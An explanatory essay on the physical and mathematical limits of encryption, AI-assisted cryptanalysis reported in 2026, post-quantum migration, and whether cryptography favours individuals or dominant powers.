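Physics sets a minimum price for ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The minimum energy for different numbers of bit operations is:

| Bit operations | Minimum energy at room temperature |
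|---|---|
| 2^64 | 0.05 joules, enough to lift an apple about 5 cm |
| 2^128 | 270 terawatt-hours, nearly 1% of the world's yearly electricity |
| 2^192 | 1,500 years of the Sun's total output |
| 2^256 | About 3 × 10^22 years of the Sun's total output |

A real search would use far more energy, because testing a single key takes thousands of operations and today's chips use much more than the minimum for each. Good Bitcoin-mining chips, which do a comparable kind of guessing, use about 15 joules per trillion guesses. At that rate, 2^128 guesses would use all the world's electricity for about 45 million years.

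But the Sun gives off that much energy every 13 seconds, so a 128-bit key might not be safe from a power that had expanded into space. A 256-bit key would be safe, because even at the theoretical minimum, known as Landauer's limit, searching every key would take roughly a hundred times the energy that all the stars in the Milky Way give off in ten billion years. A computer running at 3 degrees above absolute zero would need a hundredth as much, which is still about as much as those stars give off in that time. In principle, a computer that never erased anything could go below Landauer's limit, but nobody has built one that could do useful work on this scale.

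Quantum computers would help an attacker more. A method that Lov Grover published in 1996 finds one key among 2^n in about 2^(n/2) steps, which halves the effective length of the key. Finding a 128-bit key would take 2^64 steps, or almost 600 years for one machine at a billion steps a second. A million machines would need about seven months, because splitting the search among N machines speeds it up only by a factor of the square root of N. A 256-bit key would still require 2^128 steps. Stern (2026) lists AES with 256-bit keys among the algorithms approved to protect American national security systems against quantum computers.

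### Shortcuts

All these figures assume that the attacker has no better method than trying keys. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 2^88 possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles by noticing which letters are common.

Modern ciphers can fail in the same way. In 2022 two Belgian researchers, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE, a candidate for a new American encryption standard, in less than an hour on one personal computer. *Mathematical theorem used to crack US government encryption algorithm* (2022) describes how they based the attack on a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 without cryptography in mind, and that had been publicly available since then.

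SIKE was a form of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line. Each person publishes one key and keeps a related one private. The method requires a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than working out which two primes produced the answer (Gongora, *Digital security*). RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, depends on that difficulty.

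Attackers can factor numbers much faster than by trying every possible divisor, so RSA needs far longer keys than AES does. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's model, Claude, to help break an 896-bit test key. This took about ten days on thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. By the standard formula for the best public method, the same chips would need around a billion years to break the 2,048-bit keys that banks use. A power with a billion times as much computing would need about a year, so RSA at its present key lengths protects much less well than AES against a power with an enormous lead in computing.

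In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. The same method would break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system. "Post-quantum" algorithms rest on different problems, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum method.

### Secrecy that no computer can break

The one-time pad is a cipher that no amount of computing power can break. It uses a random key as long as the message, and its users destroy the key after sending one message. For example, they can number the letters from 0 to 25 and add each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again at 0 after 25. The key QMWCRE turns ATTACK into QFPCTO, and the key NBKYGL turns DEFEND into QFPCTO too. An attacker who tried every key would find every possible six-letter message and could not tell which one was sent. Claude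 Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof of this kind of perfect secrecy in 1949.

The difficulty with one-time pads is getting the key to the other person safely and never using it twice. During the Second World War, the Soviet organisation that made the pads printed some pages in duplicate. American codebreakers noticed, and eventually read all or part of about 3,000 Soviet messages.

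A courier could now carry 20 terabytes of random key in a pocket, enough for 20 billion short messages. A government could load a missile submarine with more key than it would ever need for launch orders. An enemy might still jam the radio or steal the key, but a breakthrough in mathematics would not let it read the orders. The one-time pad is much less useful to strangers communicating over the internet, because they have no safe way to exchange a key first.

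### Why nobody can prove that other ciphers are safe

Other ciphers in common use offer only computational security, which means that an attacker with enough computing power or a fast enough method could break them. These ciphers need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost any randomly chosen input. Multiplying large primes looks like a one-way function, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists.

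The question is closely related to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A correct key is easy to check, so if P equals NP, there is also a quick way, in this sense, to find it, and one-way functions do not exist. Proving that P and NP differ would not prove that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some cases of a problem are hard, whereas a cipher needs nearly every key to be hard to find.

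The P versus NP problem was still unsolved in early December 2026. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, says that even a proof that P equals NP would matter to cryptography only if it led to methods that were fast in practice. A method that took n^100 steps would count as fast in theory, but for a 256-bit key it would need 2^800 steps, far more than the 2^256 attempts needed to try every key.

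In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. The statement concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is calculated by taking every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiplying the numbers in each choice, and adding up the products. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

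This does not establish that one-way functions exist. Besides adding and multiplying, a codebreaker's computer can compare numbers, look at individual bits and choose its next step based on the results, and the proofs do not rule out a shortcut that uses these abilities. Computing a permanent can also amount to counting all the solutions to a puzzle, whereas a codebreaker needs to find only one. Finally, under a standard assumption, a strong form of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP, but nobody has shown the reverse.

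One-way functions might also exist without making public-key encryption possible. The theorist Russell Impagliazzo called this possibility "Minicrypt" in 1995. In Minicrypt, people who already share a key can still encrypt their messages, and anyone can sign a document so that others can detect forgeries. But strangers cannot agree on a secret key over a line that others can monitor. Governments could use couriers to deliver keys, so they would lose much less than a dissident whose contacts are abroad.

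### What AI found in 2026

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

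The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that AI had become good at codebreaking at close to the best possible time, because the world was just choosing its post-quantum algorithms and bad ones might be broken before anyone relied on them. He would not be optimistic if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography relies on, or if we turned out to live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography is impossible.

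By late November several mathematicians suspected that AI companies had found a more serious threat to cryptography. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, which relays interviews from The Times, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. He was struck that the companies had published many mathematical results but almost nothing on cryptography, and thought they were probably hiding such work or selling it to the government. Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze estimated that, as a purely mathematical problem, breaking public-key cryptography was no harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which AI had just done.

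On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices underlie two American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Claude had found a quantum method that beats earlier ones against some lattice problems, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, studied what this meant for the standards. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a group member at IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

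The papers have more bearing on the idea that a longer key always restores safety. The new method is "quasi-polynomial", which means that the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than 2^n as the problem size n increases. Suppose an attack took n^(log₂ n) steps (an invented formula). Doubling n from 256 to 512 would make the attack take about 130,000 times as many steps, while a brute-force search would take 2^256 times as many. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* points out that ML-KEM and ML-DSA avoid this weakness for now, because their stronger versions use more blocks of the same size, not larger blocks. It also mentions a separate method that needs no quantum computer and slightly speeds up attacks on some lattices. That method builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain problems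 must be.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use. Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient to use.

More serious news came two days later, on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agency called these, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. But The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the NSA and two other American bodies saw no "immediate and widespread" danger, though they expected such abilities to spread, including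 to criminals and foreign adversaries.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. In CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, he says that 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection and that people don't need to worry about their bank accounts.

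On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic explained that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

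They did not name the algorithms either. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing, and told someone who asked what was affected to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves. But Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a report that the most common form of RSA had not been broken. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, which is consistent with Prince's advice but does not confirm it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries make an attack possible now or only much easier than before.

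### A break that the victim does not know about

Unlike a nuclear weapon, which deters only if rivals know about it, a broken code is most useful while rivals don't know it has been broken. During the Second World War, Britain read much of the German traffic encrypted with Enigma machines. British commanders often sent a plane to fly over a convoy they already knew about, so that the enemy would think the plane had found it. Germany investigated its losses several times but trusted Enigma until the end of the war.

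The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy made the same point to The Times, saying that someone who had already broken a widely used code would do best to keep the break secret and use it. A dominant power could therefore learn its rivals' plans for years without giving them any reason to change their codes. OpenAI and Anthropic warned the government instead, but another company, or a government that found such a weakness itself, might not warn anyone.

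Secret leads in cryptography have lasted a long time. IBM and the NSA knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general method for attacking ciphers, but academic researchers did not publish it until about 1990. AI could shorten such leads if rival companies' models find the same weaknesses within months. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, and warned that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research.

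However, replacing an algorithm takes years, and whoever finds the weakness can start first. The two companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, while official deadlines fall between 2030 and 2035. A government that kept such a discovery secret could protect itself in the same way and leave everyone else exposed.

Switching to new encryption does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted data now to read once they can. Suppose messages must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and the attacker gains the ability to break the old encryption after z years. The last messages sent under the old system are then exposed for x + y − z years. If diplomatic secrets matter for 25 years, replacement takes five years and the attacker can break the old encryption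 after ten, the exposure is 20 years.

An attacker who could forge digital signatures could take control of computers, which would be more dangerous than reading the messages that pass between them. Computers accept a software update if it carries the maker's signature, so the attacker could send out false updates. The forgeries would be hard to hide once people began to investigate, so the attacker might save them for a single large operation.

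Victims could not easily judge a rival's claim to have such an ability. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a full break is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the program and check whether it recovers keys. Experts may need to check even a formal proof of a subtler speedup, since the proof could be correct while the theorem means less than it seems to. A power that wanted to intimidate others could demonstrate a full break without revealing its method, by decrypting a message they had chosen, but they would then start replacing the broken encryption.

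### Replacing the standards

The US government approved its first post-quantum standards in 2024 because it expected quantum computers to break the old algorithms eventually. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, federal agencies' most important systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by the end of 2030 and to sign data by the end of 2031, and most other systems should follow by 2035. British organisations should have a plan by 2028, finish the most urgent work by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. After the NSA's warning, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne repeated these dates instead of bringing them forward.

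Some equipment will be hard to upgrade. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that the components that check a device's most basic software may be impossible to update after purchase, in which case the owner has to replace the hardware. A satellite or a missile may stay in service for decades. The NSA also wants new systems to have spare memory and processing power so that they can switch algorithms again.

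A second switch may be necessary, since the new standards could also have weaknesses. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, told The Straits Times that lattice-based encryption had no obvious replacement if it proved insecure. Signatures do have an alternative, because some schemes rely only on hash functions, which turn any file into a short digital fingerprint. These schemes would work even in Minicrypt, but they produce much larger signatures, so many engineers prefer lattices.

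The review group recommended hybrids, which combine two algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each algorithm had an independent 10% chance of failing within a decade, the hybrid would have a 1% chance. But the chances are not independent if one AI system is good enough at mathematics to break both, just as nuclear forces do not fail independently if they share a hidden weakness. The risk could then be much closer to 10%.

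### Ways around sound encryption

An attacker rarely has to break a good cipher. People need to write and read their messages unencrypted, so whoever controls a phone can copy its messages before it encrypts them. iPress.ua's *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту* reports the NCSC's finding that more than half of the world's states have bought hacking tools. Early users of commercial spyware such as Pegasus and Predator mostly targeted journalists and opposition figures. AI can find software flaws that give a leading power more ways to break into devices.

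Groups are particularly exposed because a single compromised phone can leak the whole chat, however long the encryption key is. If 200 people share their plans in an encrypted chat, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of having a compromised phone in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one phone leaks the plans that year.

States can also use the law to get around encryption. British police can order suspects to hand over their encryption keys, and refusing is a crime. Britain ordered Apple to weaken the protection of data that customers store on its servers. Apple instead stopped offering its strongest encryption there, according to SoylentNews. Britain's independent reviewer of state threats legislation has since warned that that legislation is broad enough to treat developers of apps such as Signal as engaged in "hostile activity", because their work makes surveillance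 harder. A dictatorship could ban private encryption and punish anyone whose traffic it could not read.

Controlling the hardware may be the most powerful way to defeat encryption. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They weakened the machines so that they could read the customers' messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company, which shows that a cautious rival can protect itself by making its own equipment. Few countries today could make their own advanced chips.

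Even perfect encryption on honest machines protects only information and what depends on it:

| What the owner wants to keep | What encryption can do | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Hide what they say | See who sent them and when, or block them |
| Identity | Prevent others from forging a signature | Steal the key, or force its owner to sign |
| Digital money | Stop others from spending it | Jail the owner, or punish anyone who accepts payment |
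| Bodies and territory | Nothing directly | Arrest, invade or kill |
| Energy and computers | Stop others from sending false commands | Seize or bomb the power station or data centre |

Cryptography protects digital money only in part. A government cannot spend someone's bitcoin without the key, but the coins are worth something only while other people keep the network running and accept them. A dominant power that controlled more than half of the network's computing capacity could block payments it disliked without breaking the cryptography.

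### Does mathematics favour the individual?

The strongest claims for cryptography came from the cypherpunks, a movement of programmers and activists that began around 1990. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), the engineer Timothy May predicted that encryption would let people communicate and trade anonymously, and that governments would lose much of their ability to tax and regulate them. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, argued more generally in *Cypherpunks* (2012) that states ultimately depend on force, and that no amount of force can solve a mathematical problem. He thought that because encrypting is so much easier than breaking a code, individuals could make a space that even a superpower could not enter.

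The cypherpunks were right about some things. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls whose keys officials would store. It failed within a few years, and billions of people now use messaging apps whose makers cannot read the messages. But governments still collect taxes and imprison people, including the cypherpunk Julian Assange, who spent five years in a British prison. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 also showed that the NSA had gathered enormous amounts of private data, often by going around encryption.

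In his 2015 essay *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued that cryptography rearranges power. He did not share the optimism about its political effects, because researchers can develop it in ways that help either the weak or the strong. One of his examples was identity-based encryption, in which a person's name or email address serves as their public key. This is convenient, but a central authority has to issue the private keys and can therefore read everyone's messages.

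Rogaway wanted his colleagues to work on resisting mass surveillance. He suggested, among other things, using keys too large for an intruder to steal quickly. Copying a one-terabyte key at a megabyte per second would take more than 11 days, which would give the owner time to notice. Large keys make theft harder, but they don't help an owner who has to unlock the device for the police. Rogaway's view fits the evidence better than the cypherpunks' does, since the same algorithms protect both dissidents' messages and the command networks of armies that might suppress those dissidents.

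An older argument from online debates about AI is that codebreaking could even lead to a singleton. In this scenario, several powers have advanced AI, so none can easily pull ahead in weapons. If one of them could secretly read everyone else's messages while protecting its own, it would have a great advantage in any conflict. Rivals could easily miss such research because it needs no factories or test sites. The proposed remedy was to keep cryptography research as open as possible and to publish mathematical knowledge in a form that computers can check. Spreading nuclear weapons to everyone would make the world more dangerous, but spreading codebreaking methods would do less harm because people soon stop using a code they know is broken.

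Critics replied that armies can use one-time pads or combine several ciphers, and that a power with much better AI would have more direct ways to win, such as robots that steal keys or overwhelm an enemy's defences. They were right that codebreaking alone would not be enough to conquer anyone, since a state whose submarines carry their own keys could still retaliate. But in 2026 two companies found weaknesses in deployed cryptography that nobody else is known to have noticed, which makes the first step of the argument more plausible than it once seemed.

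Openness is also riskier than the argument implies. If OpenAI and Anthropic had published their methods in December, every intelligence service and criminal group could have used them for years while hospitals and power companies were still replacing their systems. Announcing that a weakness exists, without explaining how to exploit it, removes much of the holder's secret advantage and gives defenders a reason to replace vulnerable systems, but other laboratories also learn that there is something to find. The review group also asked AI companies to report which algorithms their models had failed to break and how hard they had tried. Such reports would help defenders choose replacements and would help attackers much less, but a power that wanted to keep its codebreaking lead would have no reason to publish them.
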